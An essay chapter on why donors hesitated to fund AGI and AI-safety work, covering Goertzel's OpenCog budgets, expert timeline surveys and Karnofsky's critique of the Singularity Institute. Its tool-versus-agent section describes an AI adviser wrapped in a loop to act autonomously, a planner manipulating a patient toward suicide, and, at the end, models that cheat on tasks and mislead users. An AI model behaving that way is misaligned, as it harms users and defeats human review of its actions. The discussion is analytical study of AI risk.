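Some critics who fear AI still object to funding efforts to prevent extinction, because they think it distracts people from harm that AI is doing now. In March 2023, a widely signed letter called for a six-month pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the risks of large language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary dangers. They wanted regulation aimed at present harms, which they said included the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, a flood of synthetic media and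 the concentration of power in a few companies.

Their list has a lot in common with Hibbard's. Although he expected a Singularity and they do not, he too thought the main question was who owned the machines and whose interests the machines served.

The objection has found little support as a claim about public attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and they remained more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

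Money differs from attention because a donor can't give the same dollar to two causes. If a foundation with a fixed budget for AI moves a million dollars from work on biased hiring software to work on extinction risk, the hiring work loses that money. But work on present AI harms loses nothing if the money would otherwise have bought malaria nets. Many of the largest donors to AI safety came to it from global health and other causes, so the second case may be more common, but a survey of readers' worries doesn't measure how foundations divide their budgets.

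## The belief that advanced AI is too hard to build

The rich people Goertzel approached often respected his project but weren't confident that it would succeed. A donor could believe that AGI was centuries away no matter who worked on it, that it was much closer but Goertzel's design would never produce it, or that the design was fine but the donation would be far too small to get it built.

In the donor's calculation, the belief that AGI is centuries away lowers b, the chance that people can build it in time. A bad design or a small cheque instead lowers d, the difference the gift makes, but only when the request is for money to build AGI. A donor who rejects only the design already agrees that AGI is possible, so arguing that it is possible won't help.

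### Centuries away

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and machines, thought life and intelligence were "far more complex than the current singularitarians seem to believe". He doubted that human-level AI would arrive in the next couple of centuries. LessWrong's page on AGI scepticism quotes him and also lists Steven Pinker and Gordon Moore. Moore's inclusion is notable because Kurzweil based his forecasts partly on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

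Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, reached the same estimate after attending the 2011 Singularity Summit. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* (2012), he pointed out that biologists had the complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system and still had no idea how the worm "thinks", let alone a person. He also asked whether Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, knew that it had won. But that question is about self-awareness, and a donor who wants a machine to cure diseases doesn't need it to be self-aware.

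In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained that people in his field get used to problems they can state perfectly but have no clue how to solve. They learn to ask which easier question has to be answered first, and he thought human-level AI raised a great many such questions. He had studied under Bart Selman, later a chair of the AAAI panel, and had programmed Cornell's robot football team, which taught him a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. If forced to guess, he expected "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

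He also argued that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. And since some clever people were already thinking about the Singularity, he thought everyone else had less need to. That second argument makes sense for a researcher choosing a subject, but it is a poor reason for a donor to refuse, because in 2008 the field was so small that paying one more salary would have noticeably enlarged it.

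Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He argued that a problem feels very hard to anyone who can't solve it, however close the solution is, and that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. Michael Vassar, who later headed the Singularity Institute, added that he could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

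Yudkowsky's argument shows that a donor should have been very unsure when AI would arrive, not that it was near. Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs, for example, guessed that human-level AI would take "between 20 and 2,000 years" (World Economic Forum, 2018). If a donor takes that range literally and treats each doubling of the wait as equally likely, the median estimate is 200 years, so the donor can honestly say "probably centuries". But the same assumptions give a 35% chance that AI arrives within 100 years and a 20% chance that it arrives within 50. A 20% chance is ample reason to fund some safety research, but it is much less help to someone raising money for a particular machine.

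### What the experts told people who asked

Goertzel was probably right about what donors would hear from the AI expert at their local university. At AI@50, the 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, a handpicked group of academic researchers answered a poll on when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The question was demanding, since a machine could do every kind of mental work without simulating emotions such as boredom or jealousy. Still, a donor who asked one of these researchers at random had about a four in five chance of getting a discouraging answer.

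Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years, which they were better placed to know than the date of AGI. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts, reports that about half the answers fell between 5% and 10%. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years, and at 5% it takes 400. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Hanson estimated that human-level AI would take two to four centuries, unless someone copied a brain into a computer first.

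The weakness of this reasoning is that it assumes each subfield advances separately and at a constant pace. Only one of the six experts who commented on the pace thought it was increasing. But experts on translation, chess or vision couldn't have been expected to foresee a single method that would speed up nearly all the subfields at once.

Advocates ran their own polls. In 2007, Bruce Klein asked online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. Roughly half of the 888 answers gave a date before 2050. But AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents as "friends" of an unspecified kind, and Klein was at both Novamente and the Singularity Institute at the time, according to a footnote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Donors could learn little from this poll beyond what people around two fundraising organisations believed.

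The second poll was better designed. In March 2009, Goertzel, his father Ted and Seth Baum surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build general intelligence. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and one was a patent attorney. Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones, giving dates at several levels of confidence: passing a Turing test by seeming human in conversation, solving problems as well as a third-grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans altogether.

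According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents disagreed about which of the first three milestones would come first. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its superhuman abilities.

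AI Impacts points out that people who travel to a conference about building AGI are likely to be optimistic about building it. The same applies to a later poll with more respondents, AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, in which nearly half of 60 attendees expected AGI before 2030. More than 200 people had registered for that conference, and most of them didn't answer. So the forecast a donor got in 2010 depended mostly on which group of experts they asked, and could be "never" or "within 30 years".

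### Would money help?

Respondents to the AGI-09 survey moved their predicted dates by only a few years when asked to assume that AGI research received $100 billion a year. They thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and several expected so much money to slow progress by turning scholars into administrators. Some recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded national effort of the 1980s that followed a single approach and failed. Goertzel and colleagues remark that the respondents were probably sincere, since they would have gained most from the money.

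Because of a typo, the question sometimes said $1 billion instead of $100 billion. This makes the answers hard to combine, and we can't learn much from either version about a donor with $1 million. People in a field whose main projects have a handful of staff could have good uses for another $10 million but no idea what to do with $100 billion.

The result was still awkward for Goertzel. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version, says that the experts were especially doubtful about concentrating money on a few approaches. In October 2010, between the magazine summary and the journal article, Goertzel published a budget that would have put $25 million into his approach alone.

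### Novamente's critics

By then, Goertzel had been hearing criticisms of that approach for years. His design had two main ways of learning. BOA, the Bayesian optimization algorithm, searches for good programs by keeping the best candidates, finding statistical patterns in them, and generating new candidates that fit those patterns. PTL, probabilistic term logic, draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain facts. In December 2004, Goertzel answered four complaints from readers of his draft book.

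Some said the design had too many parts, so too many things could go wrong. Goertzel agreed that it was complicated and wished it were simpler, but every simpler design he knew looked unworkable, and the human brain is complicated too. The critics had a point, because if a system needs ten components and each has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that they all work is about 35%.

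Others said BOA and PTL would not be enough and that AGI needed a more fundamental learning algorithm. Goertzel answered that nobody who said this could name the algorithm, and that they usually supposed brain research would reveal it. He added that if a closer combination of BOA and PTL could learn programs of 500 to 1,000 elements, the design would almost surely need no other learning method. This test is the best of his replies because it defines success and someone could have run it at modest cost.

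The next complaint was that Goertzel was programming too much into his system and should build a purer, self-organising learning system instead. He said he loved the idea, but that it wasn't feasible with realistic amounts of time, memory and processing power. Some readers also thought it was wrong to write logical rules into the system, because logic ought to emerge from simpler processes. Goertzel replied that his logic handled low-level patterns as well as symbols, and that it was mathematically not very different from the way connections between neurons grow stronger with use.

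The critics' case looks stronger now than it did at the time. The leading models in 2026 are neural networks with one general method of learning. A program adjusts billions of connection strengths, a little at a time, to reduce the network's errors. Developers write in very few rules about the world, and any logic the models have comes from training. Goertzel was right that nobody could afford to do this in 2004, but the obstacle was the price of computing, which was falling fast. The algorithm his critics couldn't name, backpropagation, had been in textbooks since the 1980s.

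### Dantzig, the Manhattan Project and $25 million

Goertzel answered people who said advanced AI would take centuries by saying that hardly anyone had tried to build it. In a talk published early in 2007, Goertzel (2007) proposed that computer scientists could quite possibly build powerful AGI by 2020, given a concerted and well-funded effort. He admitted that the date would seem arbitrary ("Twenty, twenty has a nice ring to it, doesn't it?"). He thought it could take five years with his own Novamente system, enough money and no bad luck, while copying the workings of the brain would take until about 2040.

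In another talk from those years, *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity*, Goertzel told the story of George Dantzig, a Berkeley graduate student who arrived late to a statistics lecture in 1939 and copied two famous unsolved problems from the blackboard, mistaking them for homework. They seemed harder than usual, but he solved them. Goertzel drew the moral that people may be failing at AGI partly because they assume it can't be done yet. He also compared AGI with the Manhattan Project, in which a government put enough money and talent in one place to build an atomic bomb in about three years.

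Both comparisons are weaker than they look. Dantzig's problems were stated exactly, and his professor could check the answers. Aaronson contrasted problems of this kind with the vague question of how to build a mind. People also don't tell stories about students who mistook an unsolved problem for homework and failed to solve it. Before the bomb project began, physicists had already split uranium and knew that the energy was there. The project also pursued several ways of producing the material and two bomb designs, in case some failed, and cost about $2 billion at the time. Goertzel had one design and wanted roughly a hundredth of that sum, before adjusting for inflation.

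Goertzel's October 2010 budget was for 33 people. Ten programmers would work on the AI itself, and five more would make OpenCog run efficiently across many machines. Five people would work on robotics and five on the virtual world in which the AI would develop. The team of 30 would also include a system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to maintain the documentation. The other three were Goertzel, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager.

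He admitted that his "AGI toddler" might take three years or as many as eight, instead of the planned five, but was sure that even a late project would make enough visible progress to attract other funders. He thought the toddler would run on a few hundred ordinary four-processor machines. His price varied, and another pitch, for a Hong Kong team that was already partly staffed, asked for only $3 million over four years to build an "OpenCog Toddler".

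Even $3 million is too much for most donors, which raises the worry about small gifts. A gift of $10,000 is 0.04% of $25 million. It pays for a small share of the result if the rest of the money arrives, but otherwise it pays for about a month of one programmer's time on a project that is never finished. A sensible small donor therefore has to guess whether other donors will give enough. A charity that buys malaria nets doesn't have this problem, because each net works without the others.

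### The AGI Sputnik

Goertzel thought one exciting announcement of a moderate breakthrough would bring in the other donors. People would "jump all over it", he said in the 2007 talk. In his 2010 post, he called this an "AGI Sputnik", after the Soviet satellite that made the world take space flight seriously. He recognized that the demonstration would also need a lot of money.

Many inventors have this problem, but Goertzel's design made it worse. He expected intelligence to come from the components working closely together, each helping the others when they got stuck. He wrote in 2010 that he had built perhaps 40% of the design, and that 40% of a brain doesn't give you 40% of what a brain does. So donors had no partly intelligent machine to look at before paying for the next part. Neural networks were much easier to raise money for. Even a small language model can write paragraphs, though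 bad ones, and larger models write better ones, so developers used each model to raise money for the next.

Sputnik avoided the problem because it was launched on a rocket that the Soviet military had paid for as a missile. Goertzel hoped his consulting business would support his AI work in the same way. But he told his 2007 audience that his clients, who included the National Institutes of Health and US Army intelligence, needed fairly simple tools for finding patterns and analysing language. None of them wanted to pay for a system that could reflect on itself. Their needs also affected what got built. In 2010 he said the finished 40% was largely the part that had been useful to customers.

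Goertzel had given the same figure several years earlier, when he called Novamente "maybe 40 percent complete" in the talk published in 2007. His measure was rough and the design had since changed, but a donor who noticed would have wondered how much progress the project had made. A former volunteer complained in a comment on the 2010 budget that the project had too many philosophers and too few engineers, and that nobody had touched his code in two years. Goertzel called the comment obnoxious and listed several components that people were working on. He also conceded that progress had slowed over the previous year for lack of money.

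### A pitch from 2013

Few of Goertzel's proposals to donors are public. One is available because he sent it to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, whose files the US Justice Department later released. In *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal*, Goertzel (2013) proposed building human-level thinking machines within eight years, with $80 million and a staff of 80. He wrote that moving much of the work to countries with lower wages would cut the cost by a factor of 3.4.

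Goertzel gave milestones for every year. In the first year, the system would learn to write programs that sort and search lists, and would hold simple conversations about objects in a game world. After three years it would pass a test for three-year-olds in that world, and after five years a test for five-year-olds. From then on, the programmers would mostly be teaching it. By the eighth year it would score well on an ordinary adult IQ test, analyse genetic data like a graduate student in biology and improve parts of its own code. He described going from child to adult as a smaller step than getting from nothing to a child.

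Yearly milestones address a donor's doubts about a design, because the donor can stop paying when the system misses one. But the later pages of the proposal show that OpenCog was far from finished. It could not yet carry out several procedures at once, its pattern-finding component was a prototype that would not scale up, and its separate rule engines still needed merging. MOSES, the program-learning component descended from the BOA approach, was perhaps the most mature, and its target for the first year was learning to sort lists. Nine years earlier, Goertzel had hoped for programs of 500 to 1,000 elements.

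The proposal also shows that he thought he needed little computing power. He budgeted about $300,000 a year for a thousand rented servers, compared with $8 million for staff.

In *Goertzel vs Epstein* (2026), Goertzel recalls that when they first met, Epstein asked him why his work wasn't already well funded if it was so great. Many donors must have wondered the same thing, and reasonably so, since other people's refusals may reflect something they know. But Goertzel says he asked "literally hundreds" of sources over the decades. If each one took the earlier refusals as evidence, a hundred refusals might contain only a few independent judgements, and a project can stay unfunded just because nobody has funded it.

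He did not get the $80 million. The larger sums OpenCog received around then included at least HK$8.9 million (a little over US$1.1 million) in Hong Kong government grants, according to Mycroft's *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million*.

### OpenCog against its dates

| When | Forecast | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | An agent that acts and talks in a simulated world by the end of 2005 | AGIRI's drive for $80,000 | In the talk published in 2007, the agent was learning to play fetch and had done little with language |
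| 2007 | AGI by about 2020, or in five years with Novamente | Serious funding | Neither Novamente nor OpenCog produced AGI |
| 2010 | An AGI toddler in about five years | $25 million | No toddler |
| 2013 | A five-year-old's abilities in five years, an adult's in eight | $80 million | Neither |

Goertzel's forecasts all depended on large sums that never arrived, so his prediction of what would happen with $25 million could not be proved wrong. He can fairly say that nobody tested his design at the scale he asked for. But he also kept finding reasons to believe in it, while the cheap evidence available, such as the 40% figure that did not change and the agent that was late, pointed the other way. A donor could decline on that evidence without believing that advanced AI was centuries away.

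In 2018 he joked to the World Economic Forum that human-level AI would arrive on 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and that he would delay it until then to have a great party. With that birthday now only days away, the date he gave looks much more reasonable than a prediction of "centuries".

### The sceptics change their minds

Hofstadter gave up his forecast in 2023. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he explained that he had learned about computers around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. He came to see AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid, and thought it would take hundreds of years to get anywhere near a human mind. Then computers did one thing after another that they weren't supposed to be able to do. It astonished him that anything like deep thinking could come from a network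 in which signals travel in only one direction. He said the mind was perhaps less complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books. He wavered between predicting that AI would eclipse people in five years and in twenty, and found the prospect terrifying.

*No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reproduces a comment in which Aaronson says he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had known of the idea, which he associated with Kurzweil, that human-level AI would emerge once computers had as much processing power as a brain, but had considered it one of the stupidest he'd ever heard. He thought somebody would still have to work out what to do with the processing power, and that this could take millennia.

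Yudkowsky was wrong too, having told Aaronson in 2008 that Moore's law would be of no use for AI. People did have to invent better methods, but much of the problem with earlier neural networks was that they were too small, and falling prices made larger ones affordable. Aaronson's rule about answering the easier questions first also misled him. Nobody worked out how the roundworm thinks, but engineers built AI systems that worked without first understanding them. Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that researchers' explanations of why deep learning works are still not good enough to predict what a larger model will be able to do. He knows of no principle that should have led him to the right forecast, though Yudkowsky had offered him a partial one, which was to be much less sure.

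Hofstadter became frightened after he stopped thinking that AI was too hard to build, and Aaronson, after a similar change of mind, took a job at OpenAI to work on safety. Sceptics who change their minds in this way, without becoming enthusiasts, may support a request to fund safety work, but they are of little help to someone raising money to build AI.

### Does AI in 2026 settle it?

In early November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. Aaronson announced the result on his blog in a post titled *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* A few days earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859,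 was settled with AI's help the same month.

AI has not reached every milestone on the AGI-09 list. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in five-minute Turing tests, but the AGI-09 researchers had encouraged respondents to think of an hour-long test, which is harder. Agents also still fail at a lot of ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Goertzel says that today's models would pass the children's IQ tests he once devised for machines but are not yet AGI.

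Forecasts of the date still differ. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record at predicting events, said 2047. Shane Legg of DeepMind gives about a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Much of the gap comes from the definitions, since a single occupation that AI is slow to master would delay the Institute's date. The Institute also polled people in April and May, before the autumn's proofs.

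The Institute's figures alone can't refute the "centuries" view, because the Institute asked people to assume that the milestone would come this century. But under that assumption, cautious people now expect it in the middle of the century. For Hofstadter's old estimate to come true, progress would have to nearly stop just after the field's most productive year. A donor who refused to fund safety research in 2005 because AGI seemed centuries away made a mistake, and a serious one if the early research would have been useful.

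Goertzel was right about the rough date and right that attitudes would change, but that doesn't mean the donor should have funded him. In 2007 he predicted that an exciting announcement would set off a renaissance of research on general intelligence within 5 to 15 years. The renaissance came on time, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 closely matched the announcement he had predicted. The money went to the people who had built ChatGPT. Goertzel was right that general intelligence could be built, but he took the wrong approach to building it.

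The cost was also far beyond anything Goertzel had asked for. Sam Altman said that training GPT-4, a model from 2023, had cost more than $100 million, which is more than Goertzel's whole eight-year budget for an adult mind. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. In three months, one supplier took in more than what the AGI-09 survey had put forward as an extravagant yearly budget for the entire field. Nearly all of the money went into one approach. The survey's respondents had expected so much money to achieve little, especially if it was spent that way, and they seem to have been wrong.

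They were right about how it would start, though. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom on two video-game graphics cards, which cost roughly $500 each. A donor with $10,000 could have bought ten such pairs. The donor would have had more trouble choosing their laboratory over others whose leaders were equally confident, including Goertzel's.

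## GiveWell's refusal to recommend the Singularity Institute

Donors who can't judge a research team themselves can ask a charity evaluator. So many people asked GiveWell about the Singularity Institute that GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, investigated the institute between 2010 and 2012, partly in his own time, and published a long explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend it. No other prospective funder of the period seems to have left nearly as full a record of its reasons.

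Karnofsky accepted that AI could transform the world and could be very dangerous. In 2012 he mentioned some familiar doubts: AGI might be far off, it might be less powerful than the Institute thought, and even a hostile one might prefer to bargain with people, as people might with mosquitoes if mosquitoes could negotiate. But he refused to recommend the Institute for other reasons, and wrote that he would have found its case strong if these doubts had been the only objections.

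### No immediate plans for more money

In June 2010 Karnofsky gave his view of the Institute in a short post on the GiveWell blog. He based it only on a conversation with Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president, and what he had read on two other blogs. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off any discussion of them. But he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. He promised to learn more and to attend that year's Singularity Summit. In the comments he raised his worry about Pascal's Mugging.

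In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's fellows programme, and some of Murray's colleagues. The Institute was spending about $500,000 a year on rather scattered projects. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Two researchers were trying to publish the group's ideas in academic journals, and the fellows were working on Friendliness and on what the apparent absence of aliens implies about humanity's future. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to assess the research on subjects like nutrition, partly to show that people can be skilled at making sense of the world.

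Karnofsky asked whether the Institute could do much more work with much more money. The staff answered that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though a project to build a Friendly AI might one day need a lot of it. This answer is nearly decisive for a charity evaluator, because an extra gift does little good if the charity has no use for it. In the donor's calculation, d is close to zero, however large the stakes. Karnofsky concluded that the Institute was not yet asking GiveWell to send it new donors. He wondered aloud whether to call it a "hold" for existing donors, meaning that they should keep giving, or a "sell".

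He told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that a Friendly AI would be astronomically beneficial if it came first, but he had doubts about the team. He wanted to see patents, publications outside philosophy, or a product that sold. He argued that people with rare insights into general intelligence should be able to produce something useful along the way in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation. The staff replied that releasing knowledge of how to build AGI could be dangerous.

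That worry was better founded than it looked, because translation research turned out not to be so harmless. In 2017 Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's leading models. But it was also a convenient worry for an organisation with little to show. The staff's own example of work that might have impressed outsiders was Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky started and then dropped because he decided it was the wrong problem to solve.

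In January 2012 a reader asked Karnofsky whether he had changed his mind. He stood by the 2010 post and added that people from the Institute had since implied they could use more money after all, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

### Tallinn and the "Google Maps AGI"

During the interview, the staff had pointed Karnofsky to Jaan Tallinn. They said Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas and had found none. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the conversation that followed, a phone call in May and six weeks of emails.

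Tallinn thought the Institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing, but he wanted it to do more. He put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and compared the search for safety tools to a patient's search for a cure for a terminal disease. Karnofsky compared that search to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was also on the call and sided with Karnofsky. When Tallinn said that they were trying to defuse a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they expected that trying to defuse it would be the most likely way to set it off.

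The emails were mostly about a program that Karnofsky called the "Google Maps AGI". Google Maps suggests a route, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. He imagined an AGI that worked the same way:

1. Work out what the user wants.
2. Predict the outcome of each possible action and score it.
3. Show the user the best action and its likely consequences.

Karnofsky thought that a well-meaning user could run this program safely because it does not act on the world. A greedy user could ask it for superweapons, but would not bother with research on Friendliness. Karnofsky therefore thought the Institute's work would make no difference in either case.

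Tallinn's best reply was that this adviser could easily be turned into an agent that acts on its own. Anyone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the AGI for the best next action and carries it out. His example was a program that keeps querying the AGI for what data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected competition to push people to do this, because an AGI that has to wait for a human response gets less done than one that doesn't.

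Karnofsky granted that adding such a program would probably be easy, but he didn't expect people to do it until they were very confident it was safe. Seven months after Google announced that it was testing self-driving cars, he wrote that hooking a car up to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

He was also wrong about how people would build such a system. He doubted that a program could learn general intelligence by trial and error, because it seemed to need a perfect simulation of the world to practise in. He expected researchers to work out how people make predictions and then program that method into a faster machine. Instead, developers trained networks on huge amounts of human writing, and the resulting programs predict well by methods nobody fully understands.

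Near the end, Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position as near certainty that the first AGI would be an adviser, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave that combination less than a 10% chance because it contained "too many ANDs". Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his view but was close enough for the time being. He thought the most likely outcome was that narrow AI would make the Institute's research irrelevant before any AGI existed. A year later, Karnofsky made the same objection about "ANDs" to the Institute's own argument.

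### The critique of 2012 and the danger of a Friendly AI

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) set out three objections to the Institute's argument and listed complaints about the organisation. Karnofsky posted it on LessWrong in May, after showing a draft to Luke Muehlhauser, who had been the Institute's executive director for six months. Muehlhauser replied that the complaints were either right, especially about past competence, or wrong for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained.

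Karnofsky's first objection was that an AGI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous. He asked readers to imagine that the Institute had achieved all its aims and had a formal argument, checked by a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people, that its AGI's goal was good for people. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the Institute then switched the AGI on.

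A proof that the AGI was safe could contain a mistake, as proofs in cryptography still do after decades of practice. The formal definition of "safe" could fail to match what the programmers meant, or match it exactly and still lead to a catastrophe nobody had foreseen. The AGI could also have the right goal but false beliefs about the world. By the Institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these would probably be fatal, and nobody could test the theory first.

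Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was very hard. The answer under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* was that not trying would be even worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. He repeated this answer in his full reply that July. He concluded that the objection failed unless there was a safer way to build AI.

Karnofsky's logic was right. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI built without any theory of Friendliness has a 99% chance of ending in disaster, and one built with the best theory has a 90% chance. The theory then lowers the risk by nine percentage points, an enormous benefit when everyone's life is at stake. But Karnofsky believed there was a safer design. If its risk is only 50%, and the Institute persuades a team to abandon it for a "Friendly" one, the risk from that team's AI rises by 40 percentage points.

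*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) challenged the 90% figure. Yudkowsky wrote that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all the expert checkers would miss something. He also denied that the Institute was counting on proof to guarantee safety. A proof could show that an AI would keep its goal while rewriting itself, he argued, but most of the work lay in finding a goal worth keeping. The challenge was fair, since Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure. But Yudkowsky offered no estimate of his own, and MIRI has since given up hope that anyone will solve the problem in time, which brings it much closer to Karnofsky's 2012 view.

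### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's safer design was the Google Maps AGI, which he now called a "tool". A tool and an "agent" both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool only displays that action, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so he thought people should expect AGI to work as a tool unless someone showed otherwise. A tool could also help researchers solve the problem of Friendliness, which would make the Institute's earlier theories unnecessary. It bothered him that the Institute had published almost nothing about tool AGI and seemed to assume that any AGI would be an agent.

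The Institute's supporters had told him that an AI that improves itself must become an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of improvements and stop. They also said that a tool would have to act to collect data, and he answered that it could suggest what to collect and leave the decision to people. Others said that people would build agents to beat their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the world would need security measures to stop them.

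Yudkowsky thought the word "tool" made a hard problem sound easy. No program can check every possible action, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route, so the plan a program finds depends partly on the shortcuts it uses to search. People may not be able to check that plan themselves. For example, a chess computer's full explanation for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions.

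Designers could insist on plans that people understand, but the program would then have to choose its words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

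Yudkowsky also pointed out that plenty of software acts without asking anyone. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because human advice would be too slow or would add too little. To explain the Institute's silence, he listed prominent thinkers who had proposed solutions to the dangers of AI without thinking of this one, and said that the Institute could not discuss everybody's favourite. He argued that the world would need specialists who could tell which design was best, and that the Institute existed to employ them.

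In the comments, Karnofsky made his proposal more precise. He started from AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program that approximated AIXI could print its plan instead of executing it. People would question the program about the consequences, adjust it until the plan looked safe, and only then act. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers would have no idea how AIXI represented the world, because it predicts by combining a vast number of programs that might describe things in terms of atoms or something quite alien. AIXI can also only pursue goals defined by its sensor input, so nobody could give it a goal about the outside world.

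The first widely used AI systems with broad abilities were tools. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it did very little besides answer questions. Karnofsky was right that a program could be useful on almost any subject without pursuing its own aims in the world.

But developers soon put such models into loops that carry out a suggested step, report the result to the model and ask for the next step. Such a loop is almost exactly Tallinn's master program. By 2026 AI systems commonly work as agents, often for hours, without anyone approving each step. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* had predicted in 2012 that tools "won't remain mere tools for long" because agents are faster and can do more.

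Karnofsky had expected only reckless people to let an AGI act on its own. But some companies that sell agents spend heavily on safety research. Agent companies gradually gave their models more freedom, which customers wanted. His answer about rivals therefore fails, because some agent developers do use safety research when it is available.

His proposal included letting people review an AI's plans for collecting data, then dropping the review of particular steps once experience showed that they worked. Many companies now manage their agents in roughly this way, for example by requiring approval before an agent deletes files or spends money. This is sensible, but it only works if the person approving a step understands it, which was Yudkowsky's point about the chess computer.

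### Too many assumptions

Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on far more specific assumptions than people noticed. The Institute's theory would matter only if AI made a sudden jump to AGI, before narrower systems had changed the world or given researchers much better ways to study the problem. The Institute also assumed that an AI's intelligence and its goals were separate. Karnofsky wrote that programmers often can't tell them apart in practice. As far as he knew, Apple's engineers could judge Siri's intelligence only by how much it helped people. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless or irrelevant.

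Muehlhauser replied that the case did not require a sudden jump. He argued more simply that machines will eventually do most tasks but won't necessarily do what people like, that research can improve the odds, and that it should start now because it may take a long time. He also described the proposed research team differently, as experts in what a mathematical design would mean for the things people value, who would not be tied to one theory and would notice when a line of research had become pointless.

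Muehlhauser's simpler argument makes the cause easier to accept, since experts on AI safety would be useful in almost any future with advanced AI. But it also makes the funding request harder to judge. Karnofsky wanted to know why donors should fund the Singularity Institute's team and theory in particular, and the argument would support a gift to a university department just as well.

Karnofsky was about half right about intelligence and Friendliness. Training on people's judgements made language models both more useful and better behaved, much as he had guessed. But capable models also cheat on tasks and mislead users, so the distinction between intelligence and Friendliness still matters a great deal.

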